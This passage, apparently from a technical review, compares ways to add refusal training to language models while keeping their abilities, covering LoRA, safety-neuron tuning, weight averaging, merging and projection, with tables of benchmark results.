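Xie and colleagues also report results that favor LoRA, along with one that is puzzling. They trained s1.1-7B using rank-16 QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to four bits to save memory. They trained it once on the original DirectRefusal answers and once on versions the model had rephrased.

| Training | Ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
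| Full, original refusals | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Full, rephrased refusals | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| QLoRA, original refusals | 58.0% | 38.3% |
| QLoRA, rephrased refusals | 59.2% | 98.7% |

With the rephrased refusals, QLoRA preserved the model's ability and made it safer than full training did. But QLoRA's learning rate was also a fifth of full training's, so the low rank may not be the only reason for these results.

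With the original refusals, QLoRA seemed to have no effect on safety. The scores on all three safety tests were the same as before training, to the first decimal place. Either the training barely changed the model's answers to harmful requests, or something went wrong with the run or the reporting. It would be odd for the training to have no effect, since the same settings taught refusal almost perfectly with the other wording.

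LoRA also doesn't prevent over-refusal. Lee and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on DirectRefusal, and the model ended up refusing most of the harmless requests in XSTest.

### How much rank, and in which layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the rank of the update on the 14-billion-parameter model. Reasoning scores generally fell as the rank rose, but only slightly between ranks 1 and 8. Safety worsened between ranks 4 and 64, but was better again with full training. They suggest the middle ranks are harder to optimize. The scaling factor, α/*r*, may also have contributed. They set α to 16, and if they kept it there, the factor fell from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64, so the model may have been slower to learn to refuse at higher ranks.

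Adding LoRA to the attention layers as well as the feed-forward layers made little difference. A feed-forward layer in these models has three matrices. The gate and up projections each expand the representation. The layer passes the gate's output through a nonlinear function and multiplies it by the up projection's output, and the down projection then shrinks the result to the original width. Training only the up projection worked about as well as training all three, and slightly better on the coding tests. Training only the gate or only the down projection gave a worse balance of safety and ability, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman don't know why.

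Training only the middle layers, 17 to 32, worked nearly as well as training every layer and better than training only the early or late ones.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also asked whether LoRA's updates avoid the directions that the original weights already use. In most parts of the network, LoRA's updates overlapped slightly less with those weights than full training's updates did. The researchers then removed the part of each finished update along the 64 strongest directions of the original matrix. This reduced safety, so they enlarged what remained to compensate. The resulting balance between safety and ability was better on AIME, GPQA and MBPP+ but slightly worse on HumanEval+. Overlap with the original weights therefore seems to be at most a small part of the explanation.

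### Why surplus rank could do damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the benefit of low rank with a simplified network that has a single weight matrix. For each task, some input directions carry useful information and the rest carry noise. The loss for a task is

$$L(W) = s^2\,\lVert P(W-\Theta)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert (I-P)W\rVert^2$$

Here Θ is the perfect matrix for the task, *P* selects the useful input directions, and *s* and σ are the strengths of the useful information and the noise. The first term penalizes wrong responses to useful information, and the second penalizes any response to noise.

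In the theory, the model starts with a matrix that is perfect for an existing ability and then trains on safety. The theory assumes that the two tasks use input directions at right angles. The directions that the ability uses therefore carry only noise for the safety task, and the safety loss falls if the model stops responding to them. Full fine-tuning deletes the ability completely if it continues until the loss reaches its minimum.

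LoRA has to divide its rank between learning safety and deleting the ability. If it spends *q* of its *r* ranks on safety, the best matrix it can reach is

$$W = \Theta_{\text{safe}}^{(q)} + \Theta_{\text{ability}} - \Theta_{\text{ability}}^{(r-q)}$$

where a superscript means keeping only that many of the matrix's largest components. The surplus rank, *r* − *q*, is therefore the number of the ability's components that training deletes.

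Suppose that refusing takes one component and reasoning takes 100 of equal size. A rank-1 update can change only the refusal component and leave reasoning intact, while a rank-11 update also deletes 10 of the 100 reasoning components. If reasoning took only 20 components, the rank-11 update would delete half of them. The damage grows with the rank beyond what refusal needs, and shrinks with the ability's intrinsic dimension, the number of components it needs.

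This would explain why raising the rank from 1 to 8 did little harm to reasoning, which is presumably a complex ability. It doesn't explain why safety fell at the middle ranks, because in the theory a higher rank can only lower the safety loss. Real training also stops long before it reaches the minimum, which is why even full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal left much of s1.1-32B's reasoning intact.

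#### Where LoRA did not help

The theory also implies that LoRA should do worse at protecting a simpler ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to refuse. They measured its other abilities with COPA (causal reasoning), MultiRC (reading comprehension) and CB (whether a text commits its author to a claim). LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and ability.

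The paper describes the ability tested here as instruction following and argues that it probably has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, but nobody measured either dimension. The chat model was also much smaller than the reasoning models, so it had less capacity to keep skills separate. In addition, COPA and MultiRC seem closer to tests of language understanding than of instruction following. Running IFEval on the 14-billion-parameter model before and after the same LoRA training would show whether the kind of ability explains the difference in results.

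### Choosing the weights that matter for safety

LoRA usually spreads its small update over many layers. Other methods concentrate the training on weights that seem responsible for safety. Qi and colleagues score each weight by

$$\text{impact} = \big|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} S(\theta)\,\big|$$

where *S* is the average safety of the model's answers to harmful requests, as a second model judges it. The gradient estimates how much safety changes if the weight moves, and the standard deviation σ is a guess at how far it is likely to move. Because choosing a token is an abrupt step with no gradient, they replace each choice with a smooth mixture of tokens.

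In ordinary models, many of the high-scoring weights were in the middle layers, especially in the attention value matrices, which determine what information tokens pass to one another. In mixture-of-experts models, the high-scoring weights were mostly in the experts of the late layers. Experts are feed-forward networks, and each layer has many of them but uses only a few for each token.

Qi and colleagues then trained only the top 1% of weights for 100 steps, using base models with no earlier safety training. The table gives the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench.

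| Model | Before | Random 1% trained | LoRA | Top 1% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 60.8% | 44.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1% | 47.3% | 34.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 34.8% | 26.9% | 7.4% |

Choosing which weights to change clearly helped the models learn safety faster. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the paper gives two figures for Llama-3-8B after training on a second safety dataset, 5.2% and 9.1%. Qi and colleagues report that the models kept their original performance.

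#### Training groups of neurons

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further and trained only about 400,000 parameters per model. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones by the activity of neurons, which are the individual dimensions of a feed-forward layer's expanded representation. They selected the neurons that the classifier most strongly associated with harmful prompts, grouped those that responded to similar prompts, and trained one shared update for each group. A matrix with inputs of width 4,096 and three groups therefore has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 trainable parameters, however many neurons the groups contain.

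Half the training data was plainly worded harmful requests with refusals, and the other half was harmless reasoning questions with helpful answers. The table gives averages for ten chat and reasoning models with about 1 to 16 billion parameters, tested on 1,000 jailbreaks. SN-Tune is an earlier method that also trains safety neurons.

| Training | Numbers trained | Jailbreaks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
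| None | 0 | 44.5% |
| Full | 7.6 billion | 1.0% |
| SN-Tune | 116 million | 50.4% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 4.1 million | 7.6% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% |

A small update can therefore teach a model to resist jailbreaks as well as refuse plain harmful requests. But training safety neurons isn't enough by itself, as SN-Tune left the models slightly easier to jailbreak than before. SN-Tune did better in Qi and colleagues' tests, where it was about as effective as LoRA, so how the methods rank depends on the setup.

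Behrouzi and colleagues report that NeST preserved core reasoning and knowledge. The reasoning questions in the training data may have helped, since they act as replay. They may also have influenced the choice of neurons. Every harmless prompt came from a set of reasoning questions, so the classifier could have learned partly to recognize what isn't a reasoning question. Training neurons chosen this way might spare reasoning, but it wouldn't necessarily help the model distinguish dangerous requests from harmless look-alikes.

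#### Do safety neurons have other jobs?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, restored 90% of a model's safety performance by changing the activity of about 5% of its neurons. Many of these neurons also matter for helpfulness, so training only a few neurons could still damage other behaviour.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found less overlap between safety neurons and general ability. Switching off the safety neurons in models that handle both text and images made the models much less safe, but it reduced performance on general multilingual and image tasks little more than switching off random neurons in the same layers. The two results are compatible if safety shares more neurons with how a model answers people than with what it knows.

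Cai and colleagues' experiment with attention heads suggested that avoiding a safety tax depends as much on a weight's importance to other abilities as on its importance to safety. The best weights to train are probably ones that can change refusals without affecting much else, but a score based only on safety doesn't measure the effect on other abilities.

### Safety as a separate module

Developers can store a LoRA update separately from the model and add or remove it when needed. If the update harms the model's mathematical ability, removing it restores the original model exactly, whereas methods that overwrite weights need a saved copy to do this. Developers can also merge the update into the weights, so that the model runs as fast as before.

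Separate modules could also help when a model keeps changing. Behrouzi and colleagues took ten versions of the models they studied that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, finance, programming and other uses. On average, this fine-tuning had raised the jailbreak success rate from 44.5% to 53.8%. They reused the neuron groups found in each original model and retrained only the shared updates, which reduced the rate to 0.8%. Each version needed its own short training run because the trained updates didn't carry over from one version to the next.

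Wang (2025), in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, describes SafeReAct, which restores the safety of reasoning models by training a LoRA update on harmful requests alone. Wang reports that the models kept their reasoning performance and refused few harmless requests. SafeReAct is based on the idea that reasoning training masks the older safety behaviour without erasing it. Wang found that removing neurons related to reasoning sharply reduced harmful answers, while removing random neurons had no effect. But removing the reasoning neurons might also reduce harmful answers just by making the model less capable, so the success of the small LoRA update is better evidence that the safety behaviour was still there.

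### Is concentrated safety easier to lose?

If a model's safety depends on a few weights, damaging them could make the model unsafe while leaving the rest of it intact. Qi and colleagues added random noise to the 1% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights that scored highest for safety, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. The same noise in a random 1% of weights raised the rate only to 15.6%. The effect was similar in the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where noise in the top 1% raised the rate from 16.2% to 56.3%.

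These models had gone through their developers' ordinary training, so safety can be concentrated in a few weights even when nobody tries to confine it there. Training only a few weights for safety might concentrate it further, but the noise experiments don't compare that with training all of them.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* gives a reason to expect some extra fragility. It links the refusals a model loses during harmless fine-tuning to the directions in which the safety loss curves most sharply. The damage depends on how sharply the loss curves in those directions and how far fine-tuning moves the weights along them.

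Suppose that, across the same 100 directions, one model's safety loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in the rest, while another's has a curvature of 1 in every direction. A random move of length 0.1 within those directions raises the loss by 0.005 on average in both models. But a move of the same length along the first model's sharp direction raises its loss by 0.5, a hundred times as much. Concentrating the curvature therefore matters little if later training moves the weights at random, but it matters a great deal if that training moves them in a direction that weakens refusal.

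Developers who control the weights can respond by freezing the critical ones during later training or by repeating the safety training afterwards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* used only 50 safety examples for its recovery step, after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Neither response protects a model whose weights are public, because anyone can retrain it. Behrouzi and colleagues designed NeST for models that outsiders can reach only through prompts, so its scope excludes attackers who have the weights.

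## Can averaging the models before and after safety training recover what was lost?

Averaging a model's weights from before and after training often recovers part of a lost ability without further training. It can also undo the safety gain, sometimes faster than it restores the ability. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters whose training covered helpfulness as well as safety, so it is less certain how well averaging works after refusal training alone.

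### Keeping a fraction of the update

If θ₀ stands for the weights before training and θ₁ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

The averaged model keeps a fraction α of every change that training made. Suppose the toy model, which can begin its replies only with "Sure" or "Sorry", has been trained for a long time on the nerve gas request, and this has moved its first weight from 1 to 4 and its second from −2 to 1.

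| α | Weights | Refuses nerve gas request | Refuses bread request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, −2 | 27% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 1.6, −1.4 | 55% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.5, −0.5 | 88% | 38% |
| 1 | 4, 1 | 99% | 73% |

Undoing half of the training lowers wanted refusals by 11 points and unwanted refusals by 35. Once the model was nearly certain to refuse the nerve gas request, further training mostly added unwanted refusals. With α at 0.2, the model also loses much of its safety.

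Stopping the training early would have produced the same models as averaging here, because the weights moved in a straight line. In a real run, averaging may do better, because random drift grows with the square root of the number of steps. Stopping after a quarter of the steps leaves a quarter of the steady change but half of the drift, while averaging with α = 0.25 leaves a quarter of both.

### Why the average is a working model

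Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another turns *x* into 6*x* whether its weights are (2, 3) or (−2, −3), but the average of those weights is (0, 0), which turns every input into zero. Large networks have many equivalent arrangements like these, and two separate training runs will almost never arrive at the same one.

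Fine-tuning changes an existing arrangement of weights only slightly. If it moves the weights from (2, 3) to (2.2, 3.1), the network computes about 6.8*x*, and the average of the two networks computes about 6.4*x*. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) offer the interpretation, without proving it, that post-training tends to leave a model in a narrow valley of the loss and averaging moves it back towards a broader, flatter one. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) points out that such explanations come almost entirely from models trained with SFT, and that few people have checked them after reinforcement learning.

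One advantage of averaging over brief retraining is that it doesn't matter whether the lost ability is hidden or erased, because the weights from before safety training still have it.

### The 2023 comparison

The best-known test is *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023; conference version 2024), a different team from the Lin and colleagues who trained models on medical calculations. They first tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model with public pretraining data, on ordinary conversations, then aligned it using Bai and colleagues' data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round of alignment, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

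As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse. Performance on common-sense questions improved at first and then declined.

To compare remedies, they collected the best answers from a full run and trained the starting model on them again, each time with a different restraint:

- stopping after two, four, six or eight of the ten rounds
- two kinds of penalty on moving the weights
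- LoRA
- distillation, here a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities

Every remedy reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the others at nearly every setting. In separate runs with PPO, it also beat KL penalties of three strengths.

Lin and colleagues also tested replay, mixing in random pretraining text, up to four times the 400 million tokens of alignment data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but, more surprisingly, worse on translation and common sense, even though averaging used no extra data. They suggest that the sample was too small a part of the pretraining text to cover every ability. (The paper gives the sample as 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, but that is the share for 400 million tokens. Four times as many is about 0.13%.) Their explanation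 may be right for translation, since random web text probably contains few translated passages. But Bethune and colleagues later found that a little replay can protect a model's general ability to predict text, so a small sample isn't always the problem.

The reward model scored helpfulness and harmlessness together, not refusal itself, so a high reward doesn't tell us how often the model refused dangerous requests. Lin and colleagues tried LoRA ranks from 16 to 512 on the feed-forward layers alone, and only rank 512 earned a reasonable reward. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used rank-1 LoRA to teach reasoning models to refuse. LoRA may have performed worse than averaging partly because Lin and colleagues' task was much harder to learn than refusing.

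Lin and colleagues repeated the test on Zephyr-7B, the DPO-trained version of Mistral 7B. Averaging again gave a good trade-off, this time between helpfulness and the older abilities. They didn't measure the effect on safety.

### A separate ratio for each block of layers

Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging by feature diversity. One model might recognize a dog by its shape and another by the texture of its fur. A model that uses both clues is less likely to fail, because the two clues rarely mislead it at the same time. In their simplified theory, each model relies on *n* features, $n_o$ of which the two models share. If the models do similar tasks, averaging them equally multiplies the strength of the evidence for the right answer by

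$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}$$

This is 1.41 with no shared features, 1.15 with half shared, and 1, meaning no gain, with all shared. There is also no gain if the tasks have nothing in common.

The theory may explain less than it seems to. An aligned model starts as a copy of the original model and probably still relies on most of the same features. If so, the theory predicts almost no gain from averaging the two. The theory also describes a single-layer classifier.

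Tasks as different as translation and chat should have most in common in the lower layers, which handle features such as word meanings. This idea led Lin and colleagues to split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and average one block at a time, leaving the other two as they were after alignment. Averaging only the lowest block improved both the reward and the older abilities. The same happened in models trained with DPO and PPO.

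They then gave each block its own ratio:

$$\theta^{[k]} = \alpha_k\,\theta_1^{[k]} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{[k]}, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \alpha_k = \alpha$$

For example, an overall ratio of 0.3 could become separate ratios of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. To choose the ratios, the researchers took about 2,000 of the aligned model's highest-scoring answers and looked for the combination that made those answers most likely. With all three training methods, this gave a better trade-off than a single ratio. In Young's theory, plain averaging follows a straight line inside the curved frontier, and separate ratios bring the model closer to the curve.

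Using six or nine blocks instead of three, each with its own ratio, raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues also tried an earlier method that sets a ratio for every layer using labelled examples of the ability to be protected. When they used reading comprehension examples, the resulting model did poorly on common sense.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) applies model merging to the reverse problem, in which a model becomes less safe while learning a task. The method merges only selected layers with those of a safe model. After this merge, a Llama 3.1 model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, slightly better than before, and gave fewer harmful answers than the original chat model. Merging every layer preserved less of what the model had learned.

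### Merging specialists

Developers can also train several copies of a model on different things and add up the changes:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

If training raised a weight by 0.6 in one specialist model and lowered it by 0.2 in another, plain averaging raises it by 0.2, which suits neither model. A method called TIES instead picks the direction with the larger total change and ignores changes in the opposite direction, so the weight rises by the full 0.6.

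How much safety survives depends heavily on which models are combined. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives scores for five versions of Llama 3.1 8B and for pairs of them added together. The labels below describe what each version did best.

| Model | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | Attacks succeeded (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 46.8% | 25.6% | 63.4% |
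| Coding specialist | 13.8% | 54.3% | 66.9% |
| Safety specialist | 1.6% | 22.6% | 18.4% |
| Mathematics and safety | 34.8% | 32.3% | 45.9% |
| Coding and safety | 11.6% | 50.6% | 13.8% |

The merge of coding and safety kept nearly all of the coding ability and was safer than the safety specialist. The merge of mathematics and safety lost a quarter of its MATH-500 score and more than half of the safety advantage. A merge that works for one ability therefore may not work for another.

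Merging also needs to be compared with training one model on all the data. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper's own merging method, RESM, breaks each specialist model's changes into independent components, keeps the strongest, and adjusts them so that components from different models don't overlap. SALAD-Bench tests safety, and a higher OR-Bench score means the model refuses fewer harmless requests.

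| Training | MATH | HumanEval+ | SALAD-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 53.1% | 91.2% | 27.0% |
| Harmlessness data only | 28.9% | 52.4% | 92.4% | 27.9% |
| Best data mixture | 29.4% | 58.2% | 92.1% | 50.1% |
| Plain average of specialists | 29.8% | 57.3% | 91.7% | 41.5% |
| RESM | 29.9% | 56.6% | 89.9% | 69.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is better than mixing data, but on Llama their evidence is mainly RESM's lower over-refusal. RESM was slightly less safe than the original model on SALAD-Bench. Plain averaging had a lower overall score than the best data mixture on both Llama and Mistral 7B. The harmlessness data did almost no damage to mathematics or code, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether merging can recover a large loss.

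Merging does work at a larger scale. *Command A* (2025), the report on a 111-billion-parameter model, found that a simple weighted average of specialist models scored on average only 1.8% below the specialists, with the largest drop in coding.

#### Merging during training

Some developers average saved copies of a model while it is still training. *JT-Safe* (2025) describes doing this early on to keep training stable and later to improve performance. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) merges all the earlier copies of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model during reinforcement learning, and one variant gives recent copies more weight. The merged model was stronger and steadier than the latest copy, so it served as a teacher for the next stage. Averaging might also limit how far a model drifts during safety training, but neither paper isolates its effect on the abilities lost to that training.

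### Restoring calibration

Hu and colleagues looked at a kind of damage that accuracy scores miss. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. They grouped answers by confidence and measured the average gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and gets 40% of them right has an error of 0.5.

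Hu and colleagues found that post-training made calibration much worse in all seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models in their main comparison, as OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. They then merged each chat model with its base model. In the table, α is the chat model's share of the merge, "hard MATH" is the hardest level of the MATH test, and ToxiGen tests how a model handles toxic language, where higher scores are safer.

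| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | Hard MATH | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (α = 0) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2% |
| α = 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| α = 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2% |
| Chat model (α = 1) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4% |

An equal average of the two models scored higher on knowledge than either one alone and had half the chat model's calibration error. The knowledge gain was larger in bigger models, exceeding four points at the best mixing ratio for the versions with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Temperature scaling, a common alternative, corrects a model's confidence by rescaling its scores, but it can't improve accuracy because the highest-scoring answer stays the same.

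But the equal mix was a much worse assistant. It lost half of the gain from post-training on IFEval and all of the gain on ToxiGen. Llama 3.1 8B was even more sensitive to averaging. With α at 0.9, it kept its accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks and became better calibrated, but its IFEval score fell from 73.0% to 39.2%.

### Does averaging dilute safety?

The ToxiGen scores are a serious problem for averaging. Moving Gemma a tenth of the way back to its base model erased about two-thirds of its safety gain and barely changed its scores on IFEval and hard MATH. Qwen2.5-7B lost its whole gain, falling from 82.8% to 58.1%, slightly below its base model's 60.3%.

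Hu and colleagues answer that the base models are already public, so a merged model adds no new danger. This argument is reasonable for an outsider experimenting with open weights, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to release a safe assistant.

Two things make the result less discouraging for safety fine-tuning. First, ToxiGen doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Gemma's score stayed almost constant up to an equal mix and then jumped, so it may reflect an abrupt change in how the model answers that one test. Second, these merges used the base model, whereas averaging the models from just before and just after safety training leaves the earlier instruction tuning intact, because both models have it. Scaling the LoRA update in *MixAT* by α is an average of this kind, because it gives the same weights as the formula above. The model kept most of its resistance to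 jailbreaks when the update was scaled down by up to half.

#### Choosing the ratio

The recommended ratios vary widely. Lin and colleagues report that α = 0.2 reduced the alignment tax without lowering reward, which is hard to reconcile with the trade-off in their main results. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default. Neither figure comes from a test of refusals, so neither is a good starting point for a model that has to be safe.

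Since averaging requires no further training, a developer can test mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The developer should first set a minimum level of safety, including resistance to jailbreaks, and then choose the most capable model that meets it. The final scores should come from questions not used to choose the model, because the best of nine candidates will look a little better than it is.

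Scaling the post-training update by more than 1, which exaggerates what the model learned, is riskier. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which this sped up alignment. But when Hu and colleagues doubled the whole update for Gemma 3 12B, the model's IFEval score fell to 10.3% and its hard MATH score to 0.6%.

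## Which remedy works best, and in which case?

Projection has performed best in side-by-side comparisons on safety data, but its lead is smaller than the published averages suggest. Merging and adding general data usually restored ability but reduced safety, and LoRA's results range from almost no loss of ability to the largest loss in the comparison. Most of these tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tried most remedies at only one setting, so the rankings are more reliable for the specific versions tested than for each general method.

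### The widest comparison

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues tried four remedies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO to train each model on 10,000 safety examples with refusals written by GPT-4o mini. For the general-data runs, they added 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public set of general instructions and answers.

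The table shows selected results for Llama. "Safety" is the plain average of the paper's four safety tests, and "ability" is the plain average of its other six tests. "Published gain" is the paper's own summary score.

| Training | Jailbreak resistance | IFEval | Safety | Ability | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 67.3% | 62.7% | 49.3% | – |
| SFT | 97.3% | 57.1% | 79.8% | 47.0% | 20.2 |
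| SFT, merged | 77.3% | 64.0% | 69.9% | 48.7% | 9.8 |
| SFT, LoRA | 96.6% | 51.2% | 77.7% | 45.6% | 12.6 |
| SFT, general data | 71.4% | 58.6% | 65.2% | 46.5% | 7.2 |
| SFT, projected | 94.8% | 60.3% | 80.1% | 48.7% | 31.5 |
| SFT then DPO | 99.9% | 43.3% | 79.7% | 43.1% | 19.7 |
| SFT then DPO, merged | 83.3% | 62.1% | 72.7% | 48.2% | 11.7 |
| SFT then DPO, LoRA | 99.9% | 16.8% | 80.1% | 32.8% | 15.6 |
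| SFT then DPO, general data | 75.7% | 59.2% | 69.2% | 48.0% | 16.8 |
| SFT then DPO, projected | 94.5% | 57.7% | 80.0% | 47.9% | 33.0 |

After SFT, merging lowered Llama's jailbreak resistance by 20 points and general data lowered it by 26. The model refused 15.8% of a set of toxic requests from WildChat before any safety training, 50.0% after plain SFT, and only 14.4% with general data.

The general data may have diluted the refusals so much because its examples were longer. The paper's token counts imply that general examples made up half of the total but about 84% of the training text. A mixture with far less general text might have kept more of the safety gain. A merge that gave more weight to the safety-trained model would also have been safer, but the paper reports only one merge and one mixture for each kind of training. Lin and colleagues ranked averaging higher in a comparison that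 didn't measure refusals.

### What the published average hides

The published gain is the average relative change over all ten tests. If $b_i$ is the score on test *i* before safety training and $a_i$ is the score afterwards, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{100}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{a_i-b_i}{b_i}$$

A test with a low starting score can therefore outweigh the others. Llama answered only 1.90% of SimpleQA's questions correctly before safety training. Plain SFT lowered this to 0.72%, which counts as a 62% loss, while SFT with projection raised it to 2.88%, which counts as a 52% gain. The two methods differ by only about 93 correct answers on SimpleQA, but this adds 11.4 points to projection's lead over plain SFT, which is 11.3 points in total. Without SimpleQA, both methods have a gain of 29.3.

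WildChat distorts the average in the same way. Plain SFT's score there rises from 15.8% to 50.0%, which counts as a 216% improvement. That adds 21.6 points to its average, more than its published gain. A ten-point loss on IFEval, which users would surely notice, subtracts only 1.5 points.

Projection has a higher published gain than plain training in all six comparisons (two models, each with three kinds of training). Without SimpleQA, projection leads in three, ties in one and trails in two. But WildChat dominates the remaining results, so this isn't a fair ranking either.

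Safety and ability are better averaged separately, in percentage points. By that measure, projection kept more ability than plain training in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 8.8 points. Its effect on safety ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 6.3. Projection therefore still looks like the best of the four remedies overall, but on Llama after SFT it kept just 1.7 points more ability than plain training, much less than the published gains of 31.5 and 20.2 suggest.

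Even these differences are uncertain, because the paper reports no error bars. It also gives two scores, 90.0% and 87.1%, for what seems to be the same projected Qwen model on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A discrepancy of that size would change the ability average by half a point.

Some further tests support projection. In a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, SFT lowered the IFEval score from 22.6% to 17.2%, and SFT with projection raised it to 23.8%, with little difference in jailbreak resistance. Sun and colleagues also attacked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with I-GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. After SFT, the attack succeeded 32% of the time without projection and 26% with it. After DPO, it succeeded 54% of the time without projection and 24% with it.

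The benefit doesn't seem to depend on this version of projection. After SFT, Qwen's ability average was 54.5% with an older method, gradient projection memory, compared with 55.7% with the newer method and 53.7% with plain SFT. The older method's safety average was slightly higher than the newer method's.

### Why LoRA's results disagree

LoRA did worst when DPO followed SFT. Llama's IFEval score fell from 67.3% to 16.8%, and Qwen's from 64.3% to 29.4%. Llama also scored 10.3% on GPQA, less than half the score expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a recognizable answer. Some of its ability may therefore have been hidden rather than lost. Yet Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA preserved nearly all of their reasoning models' ability in mathematics, science and coding.

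One possible explanation is the kind of ability. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory, LoRA should protect reasoning better than instruction following. Llama's results after SFT fit this, since it scored 16.1 points lower with LoRA than with full training on IFEval, but only 2.0 points lower on MMLU. But with DPO alone, Llama scored 59.0% on IFEval with LoRA and 41.2% with full training. Both IFEval comparisons test instruction following in the same model, so the kind of ability can't be the whole explanation.

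The learning rates may matter more. Sun and colleagues trained LoRA at 100 times the rate they used for full training, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate for both. Xie and colleagues, who also got good results with LoRA on rephrased refusals, trained it at a fifth of the full-training rate. LoRA normally needs a higher rate than full training, so a large gap isn't necessarily a mistake. But LoRA looked good in the studies that ran full training at a high rate and bad in those that ran it at a low one. This might explain the disagreement, but testing that would require tuning both methods separately on the same data.

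Training length could also have contributed to the collapse. Sun and colleagues made three passes over 10,000 examples with SFT and then one more with DPO. The model already refused nearly every jailbreak before DPO began, so DPO may have kept changing the weights when there was little safety left to gain. Low rank wouldn't have prevented this, because it doesn't limit how far each matrix can move. This too is conjecture, because the paper doesn't report results from partway through DPO.

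Tests without safety data are just as mixed:

- *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on medical guidelines. LoRA lowered its average on five unrelated tests by 6.0 points and full training by 1.9, and LoRA also learned the guidelines less well. Its largest loss was on IFEval.
- Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more when they taught mathematics to a model with 205 million parameters. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage.
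- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite in BERT, a small older model that learned four tasks in turn. Forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and at least 15.5% with elastic weight consolidation. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, 59.5% against 67.0%, so it forgot little partly because it had learned less.

LoRA is still a sensible option for teaching a reasoning model to refuse, especially since it takes little compute. For a chat model, the developer should try several learning rates and test instruction following before relying on LoRA.

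### Other head-to-head tests

Niu and colleagues compared their projection method, NSPO, with several existing safety methods. Two of these, BFPO and W-DOOR, also mix general data into the safety training, with very different results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% |
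| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

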